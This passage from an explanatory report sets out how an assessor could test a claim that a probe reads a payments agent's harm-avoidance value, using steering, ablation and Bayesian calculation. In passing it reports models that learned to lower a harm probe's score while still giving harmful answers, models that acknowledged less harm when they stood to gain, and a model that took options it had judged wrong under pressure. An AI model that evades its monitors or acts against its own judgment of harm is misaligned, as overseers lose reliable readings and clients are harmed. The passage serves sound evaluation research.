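Interventions that change a model's verdicts do not separate the three readings either. The closest real case to the company's claim is in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers asked a model whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm. It normally answered no. Adding a direction for harmfulness pushed it towards yes, but adding a direction for refusal did not change the answer. The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgment of harm,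 as all three readings predict. Adding it could also make the model refuse harmless requests, which is closer to conduct. But the model's internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed when the researchers trained models to accept harmful requests, so that representation does not always prevent compliance.

The assessor should run the verdict test anyway, because it shows whether her intervention works at all. If she can't change the model's answer to "Would this transfer harm the client?", a later failure to change its conduct may only mean that she intervened badly.

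Published results are mixed on whether intervening on a model's representations changes its behaviour. In *Echoes of Deeds*, adding a direction for moral history made models choose the moral option more often, and subtracting it made them choose the self-serving one more often. Both effects appeared in seven of eight models. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a probe that separated hazardous from benign cases almost perfectly, far better than the model's own output did. Yet strong steering corrected only 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, and it disrupted 4 of 65 correct detections. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how intervening will affect behaviour.

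For the last test, the assessor needs to vary the size of the trade-off in steps. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) did this with Claude as a monitor of conversations between other agents, where intervening in a hostile conversation meant leaving others unreviewed. Claude always intervened when fewer than three conversations would go unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose. However, the number affected Claude's choice in only three of the six hostile conversations tested. The assessor would want to measure the payments agent's response at each step twice, once with the direction intact and once with it ablated.

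She also has to check what the agent's instructions say about morality. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models drove tractors through a field where they could run over an animal without using extra fuel or swerve, which usually used 2 units out of about 200. When the instructions said that the crew's morality would count towards its score, five of six reasoning models ran over fewer than 6 per cent of the animals they met. Without that line, all six ran over more than 84 per cent. Even with it, adding four lines about how the tractor drives raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from 3 to 18 per cent. These models will accept a small loss to avoid harm, but mostly when told that morality counts, which a bank's instructions might not mention.

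The wording of the conflict matters too. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presents one conflict between a goal and a harm in three formats, to separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of the prompt's format. The model's verdict may also change once it has something to gain. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), models judging 92 internet memes on their own called 81 of them harmful, but as investors under pressure in a market for memes they acknowledged harm in only 49. The assessor should therefore take the readout during the task as well as before it.

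### Working the probabilities

Bayes' rule combines such predictions with what the assessor thought beforehand:

P(reading | result) = P(reading) × P(result | reading) / (the sum of that product over all three readings)

The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the likelihood, the probability of the result if the reading were true. All the numbers here are illustrative. She gives the knowledge reading a prior of 0.5, because a model needs information about harm to predict text. The character reading gets 0.3, because predicting text also requires tracking what each speaker cares about. The value reading gets 0.2, because developers try to make assistants avoid harm, but the way the company fitted its probe doesn't connect the direction to the model's behavior.

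| | Knowledge | Character | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the probe's accuracy (equal likelihoods) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood that the readout stays put under a reversed persona | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After it stays put | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood that intervening changes unprompted conduct | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| After conduct changes | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
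| Likelihood that conduct does not change | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After no change | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The accuracy result doesn't change the priors because it is equally likely under each hypothesis, and an equal likelihood cancels whether it is 0.95 or 0.6. For the persona test, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.45, 0.06 and 0.16. These add up to 0.67, and dividing each by that total gives the next row of probabilities.

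On the knowledge reading, the likelihood of a stable readout is 0.9 because most people's opinion of a harmful act does not depend on who is speaking. It is below 1 because a persona prompt changes the text, which alone can move a probe's score. If the model holds a value across roles, the readout should also be stable, but playing a cruel character might weaken the value's expression, so the likelihood is 0.8. On the character reading, the score should reverse, so the likelihood of a stable readout is 0.2. This allows for a model that never fully adopts the persona, or a probe that still reflects the Assistant it was fitted on.

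This result raises the probability of the value reading by only 4 points, entirely at the expense of the character reading, and slightly lowers it relative to the knowledge reading. So the company would be wrong to advertise a stable readout as proof of a robust value. If the readout had reversed, the likelihoods would have been 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and the probability of the character reading would have risen to 0.73.

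The conduct test separates knowledge from value better than the other tests do. If the value reading is true, the likelihood of the test's result is 0.8 rather than 1, because another part of the network may do the same job when the assessor removes this one. The likelihood is 0.5 if the character reading is true, since the Assistant's disapproval may drive what the agent does or may only affect how it talks.

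The 0.1 for the knowledge reading is harder to justify. An agent might avoid harm because it predicts that people would object. The result of the intervention might also be misleading. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that interventions often put a network into states unlike those it normally reaches. Such states can produce the behaviour the researcher expected by activating hidden pathways the network does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that, in a real network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason.

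Since each likelihood is a guess, the assessor should check how much the result depends on it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which uses Bayesian methods to assess whether AI systems are conscious, handles a similar difficulty by running the calculation many times to get a distribution of results. A few variations are enough here. The table assumes that the readout stayed the same and that conduct changed.

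| Assumptions | Knowledge | Character | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Conduct change on the knowledge reading: 0.3, not 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Stable readout on the character reading: 0.5, not 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Stable readout on the value reading: 0.5, not 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Priors of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Only the ratios between likelihoods affect how far a result shifts the probabilities. If conduct has a 0.8 chance of changing on the value reading and a 0.1 chance on the knowledge reading, the ratio is eight, but it falls below three if the second chance is 0.3. Better controls on the intervention would therefore help the assessor more than a more accurate probe. With the sceptical priors in the last row, the probability of the value reading is still about one in four after two favourable results.

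The figures for "no change" assume a test that could have detected a change. If an agent never takes a deposit, the test can't show that a steering vector has made it more honest. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes such a check in its comparison of models' verdicts and choices. Each scenario had a version without the pressure, and the study also instructed each post-trained model to take the wrongful option, which showed how large a gap the test could detect. One model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, took the option it had judged wrong in about a fifth of the scenarios that passed screening, more often than when the pressure was absent. An intervention could therefore move such a model's conduct in either direction. If the assessor's test would miss half of all real changes, the likelihoods of seeing no change become 0.95, 0.75 and 0.6, and the value reading falls to 0.17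 instead of 0.07.

### Why the results cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the assessor increases the downside of leaving the client's deposit alone and repeats the conduct test with the same direction and nearly the same prompts. Conduct changes again. If she multiplies by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 a second time, the probability of the value reading rises from 0.63 to 0.84.

That would be right only if the two results were independent once she knew which reading was true. If the first change came from a hidden pathway, the same direction would probably activate it again. The correct rule for two results A and B is

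P(A and B | reading) = P(A | reading) × P(B | A, reading)

where the last term is the likelihood of B given that A has already happened. Having seen conduct change once, she might expect the repeat to succeed with a probability of 0.9 on the knowledge and character readings and 0.95 on the value reading. The value reading then moves from 0.63 to 0.64, so the second experiment has told her almost nothing.

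The persona test and the first conduct test are also linked, because both use the company's direction. If the character reading is true but the readout did not change, the probe may have captured the Assistant's tastes rather than the current speaker's. Intervening on that direction might then have little effect on the current speaker's conduct, and 0.5 would be too high. Shared prompts create a similar problem, because an agent that recognises one version of the payments task as a test will probably recognise the others.

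New evidence has to be open to different errors from the evidence the assessor already has. Two probes fitted on the same sentences share any flaws in those sentences, so the assessor could fit another probe on different sentences, with labels from different people, and test it on a different task. The second probe does not have to find the same direction as the first, since Gilg and colleagues found several directions at right angles to one another that all tracked Gemma's preferences.

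### How the assessment can go wrong

The simplest mistake is to test only one persona. If the assessor does this and finds that intervening changes the model's conduct, the knowledge reading looks unlikely, at 0.14. But the other two readings have probabilities of 0.42 and 0.44, so she can hardly tell whether the model holds a value or is expressing the outlook of a character that the next prompt could replace.

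If the company picks the layer that scores best on the test data, luck can raise the accuracy it reports. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 90 per cent at each of 40 layers, and the company tests all of them on the same 100 sentences. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 96 per cent on average. Errors at neighbouring layers tend to coincide, so luck would add less than this, but it could still account for much of the difference between 90 per cent and the company's 95. The company should choose the layer on one set of sentences and report its accuracy on another.

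The same applies to interventions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* reports that testing components on the same pairs used to select them makes them look more specific than they are. Gilg and colleagues chose their steering layer on 50 pairs of tasks and measured the main effect on a second set of 150. They disclose that the two sets shared two pairs and that 38 of the test pairs contained a task from the first set.

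Steering that is too strong can also make the model incoherent. In one of Gilg and colleagues' experiments, at most 4 per cent of Gemma's responses were incoherent when the added vector was up to 5 per cent of the typical activation length. The share of incoherent responses was 11 per cent when the vector was 7 per cent of that length, and 97 per cent when it was 10 per cent. An incoherent payments agent makes no transfers, so it could easily be mistaken for an honest one. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes such failures to activations leaving the region where training usually keeps them, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that the strength needed may vary from prompt to prompt.

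The assessor should therefore check at each steering strength that the agent can still do ordinary work, including transfers the client has approved. *Echoes of Deeds* includes a similar check. Steering at a tenth of the activation length lowered scores on general tests by 0.92 per cent on average. Passing such a check doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, since a model can behave coherently for an unusual reason.

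A different problem arises if the company has trained the model against the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower a harm probe's score. With a fixed probe, the models learned to lower the score but still produced harmful answers. When the probe was repeatedly updated during training, harmful answers became much rarer. One model, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

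Even after this successful training, a newly fitted probe could detect harm about as well as a probe fitted to the original model. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) similarly found that refitted probes recovered high accuracy. So the assessor should ask whether the company used the probe in training and, if it did, fit a new one. But the new probe's accuracy does not show whether the agent's conduct has improved, so she has to test that directly.

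The calculation above also treats the three readings as exclusive, although knowledge of what people condemn can itself guide conduct. Suppose the assessor divides the knowledge reading into inert knowledge, with a prior of 0.4, and knowledge that guides conduct, with a prior of 0.1. The second kind has a likelihood of 0.9 in the persona test and 0.8 in the conduct test. After both favourable results, the value reading has a probability of 0.48 instead of 0.63, and knowledge that guides conduct has a probability of 0.27. To distinguish these two, she would need cases where people accept harmful acts or object to harmless ones.

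Reblitz-Richardson found that asking OLMo-3 to reason about the stakes before acting moved its choices towards its own moral judgments, which looks like concern for the people affected. But in other scenarios, the same kind of reasoning moved the model towards following a written approval rule even when doing so would harm someone who wasn't present. If the payments agent works the same way, it will protect clients only as well as the bank's rules do.

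### The wording that each level of evidence permits

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate which claims about a model's internals different kinds of evidence support. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations, that shows refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. If an intervention changes refusal, that shows it has an effect under the tested conditions, but not that it has identified the refusal mechanism. The table applies this approach to the company's claim.

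| Evidence | Permitted wording |
|---|---|
| The probe is accurate on held-out sentences | "Harm, as our labellers judged it, is decodable at layer 20." |
| The readout also stays put under reversed personas | "In the personas tested, the readout did not follow the character." |
| Intervening changes verdicts, and a random direction does not | "Changing this state changes the model's judgments of harm on these prompts." |
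| Intervening changes conduct when nobody mentions harm, and the agent still works normally | "Changing this state changes how often the agent takes a client's deposit in this task." |
| Ablating the state weakens restraint in several roles and tasks, and lowers the cost the agent will accept to avoid harm | "This evaluation guides conduct in these settings." |

The last line requires ablation because "guides" means that the state already contributes to the agent's restraint, and adding a direction shows only what the state can do when someone strengthens it. The company should also list the settings, including the personas, the tools and the range of costs, so that the bank can see whether its accounts resemble them.

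A claim about a single decision needs its own evidence. If the agent left a deposit alone on Tuesday, an average over other runs doesn't show that this state was the reason. The assessor would have to repeat Tuesday's run with the same input and the state removed. Joshi and colleagues point out that even if this changed the agent's decision, the result would apply only to that run, unless she also had a model of how the network behaves on other inputs.

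The company can use the first wording in the table if it has only the 95 per cent figure. If the further tests succeeded, it could use the last wording, and should then separately report the probability that the model holds values, along with the priors and likelihoods used to calculate it.
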